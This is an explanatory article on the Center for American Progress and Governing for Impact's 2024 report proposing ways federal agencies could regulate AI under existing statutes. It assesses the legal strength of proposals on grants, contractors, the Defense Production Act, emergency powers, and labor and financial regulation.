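# "Taking Further Agency Action on AI": the Center for American Progress report on regulating AI under existing law

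## What the report is and how it follows from Biden's executive order

*Taking Further Agency Action on AI* is a report listing more than 80 steps that the White House and some federal agencies could take to regulate artificial intelligence without a new act of Congress. The steps rely on existing statutory authority, meaning power that Congress has already given the president or an agency by law, usually without AI in mind. The Center for American Progress (CAP), a progressive think tank, and Governing for Impact (GFI), a regulatory policy group, published the report on June 17, 2024. Four of its eight authors worked at GFI, three worked at CAP, and one, Todd Phillips, taught law at Georgia State University.

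Congress was stalled at the time, as Axios noted in *How agencies can regulate AI without new powers* (2024). Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer had held eight closed-door forums on AI in 2023, and a bipartisan Senate group had produced a white paper in May 2024, but no broad bill was close to passing. Almost everyone in Washington agreed that existing laws applied to AI. Four enforcement agencies said so in April 2023, ten said so a year later, and the Senate group agreed. But hardly anyone had written down which laws these were, or what an agency could do with each. CAP raised that question in its invitation to the launch event, *Taking Action on AI Today and in the Future*.

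The report has five chapters. The first covers the White House and the offices under it, especially the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which directs how agencies spend, buy and regulate. The next three cover the Department of Labor, the Department of Education and the housing regulators. The last covers nine financial bodies. Four of them supervise banks and credit unions: the Federal Reserve Board, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the National Credit Union Administration. Two, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, regulate the markets. The others are the Treasury, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Financial Stability Oversight Council. Each chapter describes the agency's dealings with AI so far, then the statutes it could use, then proposals under each statute.

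"Taking Further Agency Action on AI" covers only a sample of agencies, to keep its length reasonable, and some of the omissions are large. It leaves out the Federal Trade Commission, which it says had "led the way" in applying its existing powers to AI, and the Department of Commerce, which it also considers already active. It has no chapter on the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), though the department's work inspired the project, and it omits state agencies. The report is therefore mostly a survey of powers that agencies were not yet using much, and a poor guide to who was regulating AI in 2024.

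### How a statute reaches a company

Consumer credit is a simple example. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a 1970s law that does not mention software, entitles people to know why a lender turned them down. If a bank starts refusing applicants based on a machine-learning model that no loan officer can explain, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers the act for many lenders, has a few ways to respond.

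The bureau can make a rule, which normally means publishing a draft, taking and answering public comments, and issuing a regulation that binds the lenders it covers. This often takes years, but a later administration usually has to go through the same process to undo it. The bureau can instead issue guidance, such as a circular telling lenders that a low score from a model is not in itself a reason. Guidance is quick to issue but not binding, and a later administration can withdraw it just as quickly. The bureau can also bring an enforcement case against a single bank, which settles what that bank owes its customers and strongly indicates to other lenders what the bureau expects.

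A lender that objects to the rule can sue, and a court must then decide whether the statute authorizes it. In June 2024, two doctrines affected that decision. Under Chevron deference, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, but the Supreme Court overruled Chevron eleven days after the report came out. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress before it decides matters of vast economic or political significance.

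### The inventory that most agencies did not publish

The idea of listing agencies' powers over AI came from the first Trump administration. In February 2019 President Trump signed Executive Order 13859, directing agencies to review their authority over uses of AI. OMB followed with a memo, M-21-06, in November 2020, about 16 months late. OMB asked each agency with regulatory powers to fill in a template by May 2021. Agencies were to list the statutes that let them regulate AI, the AI-related information they already collected from companies, and any legal limits on collecting or sharing that information. They were also to list the regulatory barriers that outsiders had complained about and the actions they were planning.

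The purpose of M-21-06 was closer to deregulation than to anything CAP would have wanted. OMB told agencies to avoid needlessly holding back innovation and offered them alternatives to regulation. But a list of legal powers is also useful to people who want to use them, and CAP and GFI took up the unfinished exercise for their own ends. They also urged agencies that had never replied to do so. The request still stood in 2025, when the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, listed M-21-06 in its report *Artificial Intelligence* among the guidance that placed requirements on agencies.

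CAP and GFI write in their introduction that HHS appears to be the only agency that answered in detail. A few pages later, they make the stronger claim that HHS was the only one that complied at all.

The stronger claim is wrong. A Stanford team had already checked, and Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, reported the results of a search of public documents in October and November 2022. Out of 41 agencies that probably owed a plan, five had posted one: HHS, the Departments of Energy and Veterans Affairs, the Environmental Protection Agency and the US Agency for International Development. That is 12 percent. (The 41 is an estimate. No official list of covered agencies was available, and the team's inquiry about it went unanswered.)

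The weaker claim holds up fairly well. The Energy Department had written "None" in every section of the template, and the development agency named no statutes. Veterans Affairs and the Environmental Protection Agency did offer some detail, but Lawrence and colleagues held up the HHS plan as exemplary. It listed 11 statutes that directly or indirectly let HHS regulate AI, more than 32 collections of AI-related information, ten regulatory barriers and four planned actions. CAP and GFI later gave chapters to none of these five agencies, so the gap they set out to fill was real.

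In the rest of the audit, the team traced 45 requirements in two Trump executive orders and a 2020 statute on AI in government. They could confirm that agencies had carried out 11. Agencies had missed the deadlines for seven, and for most of the others the public record did not show whether they had complied. At least 47 percent of agencies had failed to publish the inventory of their own AI uses that one of the orders required. Lawrence and colleagues attributed these failures to vague instructions and to a shortage of expertise, staff and committed leadership. The same problems could make the Center for American Progress report's 80 recommendations hard to carry out, since an agency that could not complete an inventory may not manage a rulemaking on machine learning. A better list of statutes would make the instructions less vague, but it would not fix the staff shortage.

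### CAP's request and the October 2023 order

In October 2022 the White House released the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a set of principles with no legal force, covering issues such as algorithmic discrimination and data privacy. Alondra Nelson, who had led the work on it, then moved to CAP. On April 25, 2023, CAP published a proposal for an executive order that would give the principles some legal force. It was written by Adam Conner, CAP's vice president for technology policy and later one of the report's eight authors. Axios covered the proposal in *Progressives press Biden to issue an AI executive order* and cautioned that lasting rules would need Congress.

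*CAP Report Calls on Biden to Issue Executive Order*, the think tank's release, lists nine requests, several of which clearly foreshadow the 2024 report. Conner wanted agencies to follow the Blueprint in their own use of AI. He also wanted the government to assess every AI tool that agencies or their contractors deployed against a risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and agencies to use all their existing authorities against violations involving AI.

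President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. It included much of what CAP had asked for, though other groups had also made requests and CAP's list was surely not its only source. The order set out eight principles and a series of tasks, many with deadlines. GAO counted over 100 requirements, and Stanford HAI's *By the Numbers* counted 150. The order told HHS and the Department of Agriculture to publish plans on the use of automated systems in public benefits, a task the Bipartisan Policy Center (2023) highlighted in a review of the order's health provisions. It also set reporting requirements for developers of the most powerful models.

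An executive order of this kind creates no new power over private companies. It directs agencies in using the powers Congress has already given them, and a later president can revoke it, as President Trump did in January 2025. While the order was in force, agencies seem to have taken it more seriously than its predecessors. GAO examined 13 of its requirements on management and hiring, all due by the end of March 2024, and found that agencies had fully carried out all of them. These were among the easier requirements, such as setting up a task force on recruiting technical staff, so comparing this result with the Stanford figures makes the Biden order look somewhat better than it should.

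### M-24-10 and its minimum practices

OMB was given the task that matters most for CAP and GFI. On March 28, 2024, after a draft and a month of public comment, it issued *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a memo better known as M-24-10. In *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, Friedler and Selbst (2025) call documents of this kind "intermediate instruments" and write that legal scholars tend to overlook them. Friedler had contributed to the memo while at the White House.

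OMB singled out "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" AI, which are roughly systems whose output serves as a principal basis for a decision or action that significantly affects people's safety or rights. An appendix listed uses that OMB presumed to qualify. Agencies had to adopt a set of minimum practices for these systems by December 1, 2024 or stop using them.

| Minimum practice | What the agency had to do | Applied to |
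|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Document the purpose, expected benefit, risks and data quality | Safety and rights |
| Real-world testing | Show that the system works in conditions close to those of actual use | Safety and rights |
| Independent evaluation | Have someone outside the development team review the assessment and the tests | Safety and rights |
| Ongoing monitoring | Watch for declining performance and changes in the system's effects | Safety and rights |
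| Regular risk review | Repeat the testing and review at least once a year and after major changes | Safety and rights |
| Mitigation | Reduce new risks, or stop using the system if they remain unacceptable | Safety and rights |
| Training | Teach operators to interpret the output and not to trust it blindly | Safety and rights |
| Human oversight | Identify decisions that the AI may not make without extra human involvement | Safety and rights |
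| Public notice | Describe the system in plain language and tell the people it is likely to affect | Safety and rights |
| Discrimination assessment | Look for unequal performance across demographic groups and correct harmful disparities | Rights only |
| Consultation | Seek the views of affected communities and use them | Rights only |
| Discrimination monitoring | Keep checking for discrimination after deployment | Rights only |
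| Individual notice | Tell people when the AI contributes to a decision against them | Rights only |
| Appeal | Offer timely human review and a possible remedy, where practicable | Rights only |
| Opt-out | Let people choose a human alternative, where practicable | Rights only |

An agency's chief AI officer could waive a practice that would raise overall risk or seriously impede critical operations, and OMB could grant one extension of up to a year. The intelligence agencies were exempt from the practices. Even with these exceptions, unlike the Blueprint, the list was specific enough for someone outside the agency to check.

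OMB stated, however, that the memo governed only agencies' own use of AI and created no rights or obligations for the public. It expressly excluded the rules that agencies write for everyone else. In a footnote, OMB encouraged agencies to consider including the practices in their criteria for federal financial assistance, such as grants, but did not require it. For AI purchases, OMB mostly made recommendations and promised to work out later how to bring contracts into line with the memo.

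The executive order gave agencies specific tasks, and M-24-10 regulated only the government's own use of AI. "Taking Further Agency Action on AI," by CAP and GFI, responds to these limits by repeatedly proposing to extend the memo's minimum practices to federal grant recipients, contractors, the systems states use to run benefit programs, and private firms. It also refers often to the memo's appendix of uses presumed to be high-risk.

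OMB could impose the practices on federal agencies because they are part of the executive branch. State unemployment offices, banks and landlords are not, so extending the practices to them requires other legal authority. For each, the report has to find a statute that lets some agency attach a condition to a grant, put a clause in a contract or write a rule, and the statute must have a purpose that an AI safeguard can plausibly serve. The practices themselves are largely borrowed, and much of the report is a close reading of old laws that might support them.

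Borrowing the OMB memo's practices created a small problem because the report and the memo define AI differently. CAP and GFI use the 2023 order's definition, which takes its wording from a defense act passed in 2020. OMB took its definition from an earlier defense act and excluded software whose behavior follows only from rules that people wrote. Many older benefits systems work this way, so an agency that copied the memo's practices into a rule for the states would have to decide whether those systems counted as AI. OMB replaced the memo with M-25-21 in April 2025.

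The report's conclusion is much more cautious about its 80-odd proposals than CAP's press release, *CAP and GFI Detail Untapped Executive Authority To Regulate AI*. In the release, GFI's executive director Rachael Klarman, another of the report's eight authors, called it "a blueprint for taking swift and far-reaching actions." In the conclusion, CAP and GFI write that they do not mean to set a definitive agenda, and offer a range of proposals from which agencies could put together their own plan. They add that some "may not be worth pursuing," and they want feedback and more exhaustive research before the government adopts any of them.

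## Proposals for the White House: federal money, contracts and emergency powers

The report's first chapter, *The White House*, covers powers over money that the government gives out or spends, and powers for national defense and emergencies. The spending powers mostly affect people and firms that take federal funds. The defense and emergency powers could affect any AI developer, but their legal basis gets weaker the further the report extends them.

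### Grants and regulatory review

Government spending equaled more than a quarter of the US economy in 2022, and CAP and GFI want OMB to keep that money from paying for harmful AI. Federal law (31 U.S.C. §§ 503 and 6307) lets OMB set financial policy for the executive branch and issue guidelines on grants. OMB used these powers in 2014 to issue the uniform guidance (2 C.F.R. Part 200), the common rulebook for federal awards. It requires agencies to publish a notice of each funding opportunity, review applications on their merits, and consider the risk of funding each applicant, based on its finances, management and past performance.

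CAP and GFI propose that agencies consider applicants' use of AI when awarding federal funds. The funding notice would tell applicants that the risk review covers their use of AI, and the published award would include the results of that review. They also propose guidance extending M-24-10's minimum practices to recipients of grants and loans. A city applying for police funding, for example, might have to show how it had tested its facial recognition system.

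OMB has limited power to impose these changes through the uniform guidance. Agencies may make exceptions to it, and must do so when the statute behind a grant requires it, so CAP and GFI propose only what those statutes allow. The three changes also suit competitive grants better than programs like Medicaid, which pay states by formula, so the agency cannot pick a less risky applicant. The timing was also awkward, because OMB had finished a general revision of the guidance in April 2024, two months before the report came out.

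In August 2025 President Trump used the same power for a different purpose, ordering OMB to revise the uniform guidance so that agencies could more easily end grants that no longer matched their priorities. Congress has since slowed changes to the grant rules through a stopgap funding law of September 2026, which keeps existing guidance on federal financial assistance in place until December 11, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's staff summary, *Division A*.

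Agencies send their significant draft rules to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of OMB, for review, along with an analysis of costs and benefits. CAP and GFI propose adding a brief assessment of two questions: how the rule might affect AI, and how companies' use of AI might keep the rule from working. The second question seems more useful. For example, a rule on overtime pay may assume that a supervisor records the hours, and it may fail where software rounds them down. CAP and GFI also propose a presidential memo calling on agencies to complete OMB's 2020 inventory of legal powers.

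Neither step would bind a company, and a later president could cancel both. In 2024, independent agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission were outside this review, and the president could only encourage them to take part. The report's chapter on finance is mostly about these agencies. In February 2025, President Trump ordered them to submit their significant rules for review, so the same proposal would cover more agencies today.

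### Contractors and the "economy and efficiency" test

Federal contractors employ about one in five US workers, so a condition in federal contracts can work almost like a labor law. The Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949 (FPASA) lets the president set policies he considers necessary to carry out the act, which aims to make government purchasing economical and efficient. Presidents have interpreted this power broadly, using it to set wage and price standards, to make contractors tell workers about their right not to join a union, and, in 2016, to require paid sick leave.

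The 2023 executive order called only for nonbinding guidance on discrimination in contractors' hiring, which the Labor Department published in April 2024. CAP and GFI propose a binding rule that would also cover how contractors manage people after hiring them. The Federal Acquisition Regulatory Council, which writes the government's purchasing rules, would issue it. Contractors would have to test automated management software before using it and monitor it afterwards, partly to ensure they pay workers for all their time. They would also have to tell workers about the software, adjust it for workers with disabilities and protect workers' privacy. The rule would also set requirements on quotas and the pace of work.

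To defend such a rule, the government would have to connect it to economy and efficiency. CAP and GFI rely on *Chamber of Commerce v. Napolitano* (2009), in which a federal court in Maryland upheld a requirement that contractors use E-Verify, a government system for checking that employees may work in the country. President George W. Bush had reasoned that contractors with fewer undocumented workers would face fewer immigration enforcement actions and so be more dependable suppliers. The court required a "reasonably close nexus" between the policy and the act's goals, but it accepted any reasonable and rational explanation and did not require Bush to support his with evidence in a record.

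CAP and GFI make a similar argument about AI. They say biased hiring software can raise turnover and expose a contractor to lawsuits, workers under constant surveillance make more mistakes, and the government bears some of the cost. This argument would probably meet the standard in *Napolitano*.

But some courts had become stricter by 2024. Three federal appeals courts, the Fifth, Sixth and Eleventh Circuits, had blocked President Biden's order that contractors' employees be vaccinated against COVID-19. CAP and GFI respond to the Fifth Circuit, which used the major questions doctrine and objected that the order governed the conduct of employees and not just their employers. They call that decision "largely irrelevant" because an AI rule would govern only employers. They do not respond to the Sixth Circuit, which held in *Commonwealth v. Biden* (2023) that the act concerns the government's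 own purchasing system and does not let the president make contractors' internal operations more efficient. A rule defended by pointing to turnover and stress in a contractor's workplace seems open to that objection.

In the other setback, a Texas district court had blocked a $15 minimum wage for contractors' workers in three states. CAP and GFI reply that an AI rule would cost contractors much less and would amount to quality assurance, which any buyer cares about. This argument is convincing for testing and monitoring, but much less so for limits on quotas and pace, which regulate working conditions much as a minimum wage does.

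Appeals courts disagreed about the wage order. The Tenth Circuit upheld it for seasonal recreation workers in April 2024, shortly before the report came out, and called the test lenient. In November 2024 the Ninth Circuit held in *Nebraska v. Su* that the order exceeded the president's authority. The Supreme Court declined to hear the Tenth Circuit case in January 2025. The Fifth Circuit reversed the Texas court the next month, so CAP and GFI were right to doubt the Texas decision. President Trump revoked the wage order in March 2025, leaving the disagreement unresolved. A contractor rule on AI would therefore have a fair chance of surviving a legal challenge in some parts of the country but a poor one in others.

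One small purchasing proposal did come about. CAP and GFI had asked OMB to keep agencies from getting locked into a single AI supplier. OMB's fall 2024 memo on buying AI addressed this, as did the Trump administration's April 2025 replacement.

### The Defense Production Act and the duty to report

The Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950 mostly concerns supply. At a June 2025 hearing, *Evaluating the Defense Production Act*, William Russell of the GAO gave the House Committee on Financial Services figures for fiscal years 2018 to 2024. Agencies gave contracts or orders more than 2.5 million priority ratings, which require a company to serve national defense needs before other customers. They also made 222 investments in manufacturing capacity, worth about $3.2 billion. They used the act's power to collect information much less often, and Russell counted 17 industry assessments that agencies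 had requested or completed, including one on microelectronics. CAP and GFI call this information-gathering power underused and think it may be the government's best chance to look inside certain AI models.

The 2023 executive order had already used it. Section 4.2 told the Department of Commerce to require reports from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models." These are broadly capable models that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Until Commerce set its own threshold, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies had to report, on an ongoing basis:

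- their current and planned training activities, and how they protected them from tampering and attack
- who owned and possessed the model's weights, and how they protected those weights
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm, and the steps taken in response

Anyone with a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power.

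CAP and GFI summarize the duty loosely, writing that companies must report "training parameters, model weights, and 'red-teaming' testing results." Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. The order required companies to report "the ownership and possession of the model weights," not to hand over the weights themselves. Chilson's (2024) testimony to a House subcommittee, *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, described this part more accurately, even though he wanted the whole duty removed.

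CAP and GFI argue that the act would support more than the order demanded. Their argument has three steps:

1. Under 50 U.S.C. § 4555, the president may obtain information "necessary or appropriate" to administer the act, or information for studies of how well US industry can support national defense.
2. The act's definition of "national defense" includes protecting and restoring critical infrastructure.
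3. "Critical infrastructure" means systems and assets, physical or digital, so vital that losing them would badly damage national security, including the economy and public health.

"Taking Further Agency Action on AI" concludes that the power covers at least any AI application that seriously threatens basic services, the economy or public health. It would also cover models already on the market, which the administration planned to leave out, according to press reports. And the president could make one-off demands for information that goes well beyond the order's list.

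The report is probably right about existing models, since the provisions it quotes don't distinguish old products from new ones. The rest of its argument is weaker. The definition of critical infrastructure describes things worth protecting, such as a power grid. A model that could help someone attack the grid is not itself critical infrastructure, so the argument has to depend on the word "protection." The broader of the two information powers is also tied to administering the act, so the government would have to say which function of the act the information served.

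Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, argued that even the order's original duty was unlawful. He made three objections:

- The act exists to spur defense production. Commerce would be using it to supervise an industry indefinitely, and might even discourage production by putting burdens on the largest models.
- The Constitution gives lawmaking to Congress, which was considering dozens of AI bills at the time. A general reference to the act could not replace a decision by Congress.
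- The act is an emergency power, and there was no emergency. AI was advancing quickly, the United States was ahead, and the order did not say what would bring the supposed emergency to an end.

The objection about emergencies is the weakest. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a bill that would let presidents use the priority power only in a declared emergency or disaster. This would be a new condition, since presidents can now use the power whenever they consider it necessary or appropriate for national defense. The constitutional objection depends on the first objection, because if the act does authorize the reports, Congress has already decided the matter. The point about production is serious. Studies of industry are a normal use of the act, as Russell's figures show, but a standing duty to report safety tests is quite different from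 a study of whether the country can make enough microelectronics.

Dean Ball, a policy writer who later worked on AI in the Trump White House, disagreed with Chilson about the law. In *What Overruling Chevron Means for AI*, a July 2024 essay in Hyperdimensional, he wrote that the act "unambiguously allows this per se," and he supported basic reporting by the most advanced developers. But he worried that once companies and Commerce officials were emailing each other, an official might suggest changing a safety practice or holding back a model until after an election. Only the company could sue, and Ball was not sure on what grounds. Republicans in Congress had raised a similar fear in late 2023, when Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers said the reporting duty moved the country toward "a permission based approval process." A Commerce adviser, Saif Khan, told her it was "really just an information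 gathering exercise," Axios reported.

In September 2024 Commerce proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. Commerce cited its power under the act to study industry, which partly answered Chilson's complaint that the order named no specific provision. The rule was still unfinished when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so no court ruled on the dispute.

The act's future has since become less certain. Most of it expires unless Congress renews it, and the information power is not among the four permanent provisions listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). The act lapsed in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, and Congress has kept it in force with short extensions. The latest, in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), runs to December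 11, 2026. The modernization bill, which would renew the act until 2031, passed a House committee 41 to 0 in April 2026 but had no Senate companion by mid-August.

The Trump administration also considered using the Defense Production Act on an AI company, but to obtain its technology rather than information about it. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the act against Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, if the company did not accept the Pentagon's terms for military use by that Friday. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, wrote that the legal answer depended on exactly what the government was demanding, and that the act's ambiguities "cut both ways." Lawfare reported that by Friday the administration had apparently dropped the threat and chosen instead to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

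The episode is awkward for CAP and GFI because any president can read "national defense" broadly. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) quoted Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, as saying Congress had not passed the act to provide "tools to extort American companies." Grabow (2026), writing from a libertarian perspective in *The Defense Production Act*, criticized presidents of both parties for subsidizing favored industries under an "ever-expanding definition of national defense."

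Still, the need for information that CAP and GFI identified remains. In October 2026, a White House task force told AI companies to disclose and fix security incidents involving their models. Its statement specified no penalty or means of enforcement, according to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. The DPA's information power could provide both, because willfully refusing a demand under it is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison.

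### Emergency powers

An AI system might also become dangerous too quickly for reports or rules to help. CAP and GFI give as examples trading programs that all sell the same asset at once and crash the market, and AI that makes biological weapons easier to develop. They propose that the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president, write a memo setting out such scenarios, the criteria that would trigger a response, and the legal powers available. Their model is the National Response Plan, which the government drew up after the attacks of September 11, 2001. They suggest asking the Justice Department for a published opinion on whether the responses would be legal, and they want the White House to share its plans with Congress and, where possible, the public.

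The president can order a memo under existing powers, and it is better to get legal advice before an emergency than during one. CAP and GFI suggested adding the plan to the national security memorandum on AI that the 2023 executive order required. President Biden signed that memorandum in October 2024, but its published part contained no such triggers.

The most important power on the report's list is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). Once the president has declared a national emergency, the act lets him block or regulate many transactions in which foreigners have an interest. Presidents had declared 69 emergencies under it by the time of the report. The emergency must involve a threat that is "unusual and extraordinary" and has its source "in whole or substantial part outside the United States." Some of the proposed uses easily meet this requirement, such as freezing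 the assets of foreign groups behind an AI attack or sanctioning foreigners who steal American AI code.

CAP and GFI go much further by suggesting that the president might be able to prohibit transactions and payments related to a dangerous model even if an American company trained it in an American data center. The chips probably came from a factory abroad, so they suggest that the threat might count as having a foreign source. They offer this only as something for the administration to explore. They also misquote the test here as "unusual *or* extraordinary," which makes it sound easier to meet.

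The argument rests on a confusion between the source of an input and the source of a threat. If a model made in California attacks banks, the danger comes from the model and whoever built or directed it, and would be the same if the chips had come from Arizona instead of abroad. Most complex products contain foreign parts, so on this reading almost any domestic danger would qualify and the limit would mean very little. The argument would be stronger if the chips themselves were the problem, for example because a foreign government had tampered with them, or if foreign agents had stolen the model and were running it overseas.

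A second obstacle is that the act's main power over property applies only to property in which a foreign country or national "has any interest," language that CAP and GFI quote in an endnote but do not discuss. Once a company has bought its chips outright, the foreign factory that made them usually has no remaining interest in them. In another endnote, CAP and GFI acknowledge that the act exempts "information or informational materials," and that TikTok won a preliminary injunction when the first Trump administration used the act against it. An AI developer could try the same defense. According to a Congressional Research Service report that they cite, no president had ever used the act for a mainly domestic policy, although some scholars think it would be permissible.

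The Supreme Court has since read the act narrowly. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, it held 6–3 in February 2026 that the president's power to "regulate" imports in an emergency does not include imposing tariffs. The ruling left in place the powers to freeze assets and block transactions, and it did not decide the chip question because the case did not concern what makes a threat foreign. But three of the six justices in the majority also relied on the major questions doctrine, even though the case involved foreign trade and a declared emergency. A president who claimed power over American AI companies because of where their chips were made could expect courts to demand the same clear authorization, and would have even more trouble showing it.

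CAP and GFI also point to the Communications Act of 1934. Under 47 U.S.C. § 606(c), the president can suspend or change the rules for devices that emit electromagnetic radiation, and can close radio stations, during war, a "state of public peril" or another national emergency. CAP and GFI note that this power covers an enormous number of everyday devices, including smartphones. But data centers connect to the world mainly by cable, and the act lets the president close wire facilities only when there is a state or threat of war. In any other emergency, he could not use the act to cut off a data center running an AI model, although he could restrict people's phones.

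## Proposals for labor, education, housing and financial regulators

The report's other four chapters cover agencies that routinely regulate employers, schools, housing and finance, mostly under laws that courts have interpreted for decades. The table lists the main proposals from these chapters. The financial chapter usually uses the word "require" without explaining how regulators would impose the requirement, and the table counts those proposals as binding rules.

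| Agency | Statute | Main proposal | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Labor | Occupational Safety and Health Act | Safety standard for software that manages workers | Binding rule, with guidance and enforcement until then |
| Department of Labor | Fair Labor Standards Act | Records of how algorithms set pay; no rounding of digital timesheets | Binding rule on records; guidance on rounding |
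| Department of Labor | Employee Retirement Income Security Act | Human appeals when a benefit plan denies a claim | Binding rule |
| Department of Education | Civil rights and disability laws | Explain how they apply to AI in discipline and cheating detection | Guidance |
| Department of Housing and Urban Development | Fair Housing Act | Explain how the ban on discriminatory advertising applies to algorithms | Guidance |
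| Federal Housing Finance Agency | Dodd-Frank Act | Standards for automated home valuation, including at nonbank lenders | Binding rule |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Fair Credit Reporting Act | Treat makers of workplace surveillance software as credit reporting agencies | Mostly guidance |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Explainable lending models and periodic bias reviews | Binding rule |
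| Federal Reserve, Comptroller of the Currency, Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, National Credit Union Administration | Bank and credit union safety laws | Explainable risk models; enough capital to survive sudden withdrawals | Binding rule |
| Treasury, with bank and market regulators | Bank Secrecy Act | Standards for AI that looks for money laundering | Binding rule |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | Securities Exchange Act; Investment Advisers Act | Explainable investment advice in the client's best interest | Binding rule |
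| Commodity Futures Trading Commission | Commodity Exchange Act | Explainable risk models; red-team tests at exchanges and clearinghouses | Binding rule |
| Financial Stability Oversight Council | Dodd-Frank Act | Designate AI and cloud companies as systemically important | Designation by vote |

### Software that manages workers

Electronic surveillance and automated management (ESAM) is the report's term for software that monitors workers and sets their pace, schedule, pay or discipline. In a warehouse, for example, a scanner might record the seconds between packages, and software might flag anyone who falls behind. In the labor chapter, the Center for American Progress and GFI argue that such systems push people to work at speeds that injure them. They point to Amazon, which employed about a third of US warehouse workers in 2021 but accounted for 49 percent of warehouse injuries. Washington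 State's labor department cited Amazon that year and found a "direct connection" between the company's ESAM and muscle and joint disorders.

CAP and GFI want the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Labor Department, to write a safety standard for ESAM. The statute seems broad enough to allow this. It defines a standard as requiring practices or methods "reasonably necessary or appropriate" for safe and healthful work, and Congress passed it in 1970 partly because new industrial processes were creating hazards faster than anyone could study them. But the Supreme Court held in 1980 that OSHA must first find a significant risk that the standard would reduce. OSHA would therefore have to separate the effect of the software from the effect of a high quota, which a human supervisor could also enforce. CAP and GFI propose collecting some of the evidence by adding automated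 systems to the form on which employers log injuries.

The history of ergonomics rules is a bigger obstacle. The chapter lists ergonomic risk among the hazards OSHA has regulated, but Congress repealed OSHA's ergonomics standard in March 2001, months after OSHA issued it. The law Congress used also bars an agency from reissuing a repealed rule in substantially the same form without new legislation. A standard on software-driven quotas would be narrower than the old one, but employers would argue in court that the bar still applies.

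Standards also take a long time. GAO found in 2012 that OSHA had taken more than seven years on average to finish one. CAP and GFI acknowledge the delay and suggest that OSHA rely in the meantime on the general duty clause, which requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognized hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm. OSHA can enforce the clause immediately, but it has to prove the hazard and a feasible remedy in each case. The clause therefore suits back injuries much better than the stress of constant monitoring, which the proposed standard would also cover.

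OSHA did not propose an ESAM standard before President Biden left office, but it settled its ergonomics cases against Amazon in December 2024. The company agreed to pay $145,000 and take ergonomic measures across its warehouses. The U.S. Department of Labor also published voluntary best practices for AI at work, which the Economic Policy Institute's *Protecting and empowering workers in an age of artificial intelligence* describes as a roadmap for responsible use.

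The chapter's proposals on pay and benefits need less new evidence. Under the Fair Labor Standards Act, the Labor Department can decide what pay records employers keep, and CAP and GFI want it to require records showing how an algorithm calculated a worker's wages. But the act protects only employees, and much of the concern about algorithmic pay involves ride-hailing and delivery workers, whom companies usually classify as independent contractors. In 2024 the department adopted a test that made more of them employees, but in May 2025 it told its investigators to stop applying that test.

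CAP and GFI would let employers round working time only if they track it by hand. Federal regulations now let employers round to the nearest quarter-hour, a convenience from the days of paper time cards. Someone who clocks out at 5:07 every day may lose seven minutes of pay each time, or about 29 hours over 250 working days. Rounding is allowed on the assumption that such losses and gains even out over time, but employers with precise digital records don't need to rely on it.

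For health and retirement plans, CAP and GFI rely on a 1974 law that entitles people to a "full and fair review by the appropriate named fiduciary" when a plan denies a claim. A fiduciary is a person or organization with legal duties to the plan's members, so there is a good argument that software cannot conduct the review alone. A rule would still have to specify how much the human reviewer must do, or a fiduciary could approve whatever the software recommended. CAP and GFI also want states to audit the software that decides unemployment claims. Michigan's system wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of fraud between 2013 and 2015. None of these proposals became a rule under President Biden.

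### Discrimination in schools and housing

The education chapter mostly proposes guidance. The Center for American Progress and GFI wanted the Education Department to explain that civil rights law applies when AI leads a school to discipline students of color more often, or when cheating-detection software wrongly flags students with disabilities. They also wanted it to recognize that some students may need AI tools as a disability accommodation. The one stronger proposal would require companies that service federal student loans to give accurate answers through their chatbots and let borrowers reach a human in a reasonable time.

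The U.S. Department of Education published civil rights guidance on AI in November 2024. It covered teaching and school safety, and warned that AI can contribute to discrimination on a mass scale. The 2023 executive order had already given the department a year to produce resources on nondiscriminatory uses of AI, so the guidance would probably have appeared without the CAP report.

How much such guidance can do depends largely on disparate impact, meaning discrimination shown by a practice's unequal effects on protected groups, without proof of intent. Suppose a school buys a cheating detector that wrongly accuses twice as many Black students as white students. The school and the vendor may not have intended this or even known about it. Since 2001, the Supreme Court has allowed private lawsuits under Title VI, the 1964 law against racial discrimination in federally funded programs, only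 over intentional discrimination. Challenges to unequal effects therefore depend on the department's regulations and its willingness to enforce them.

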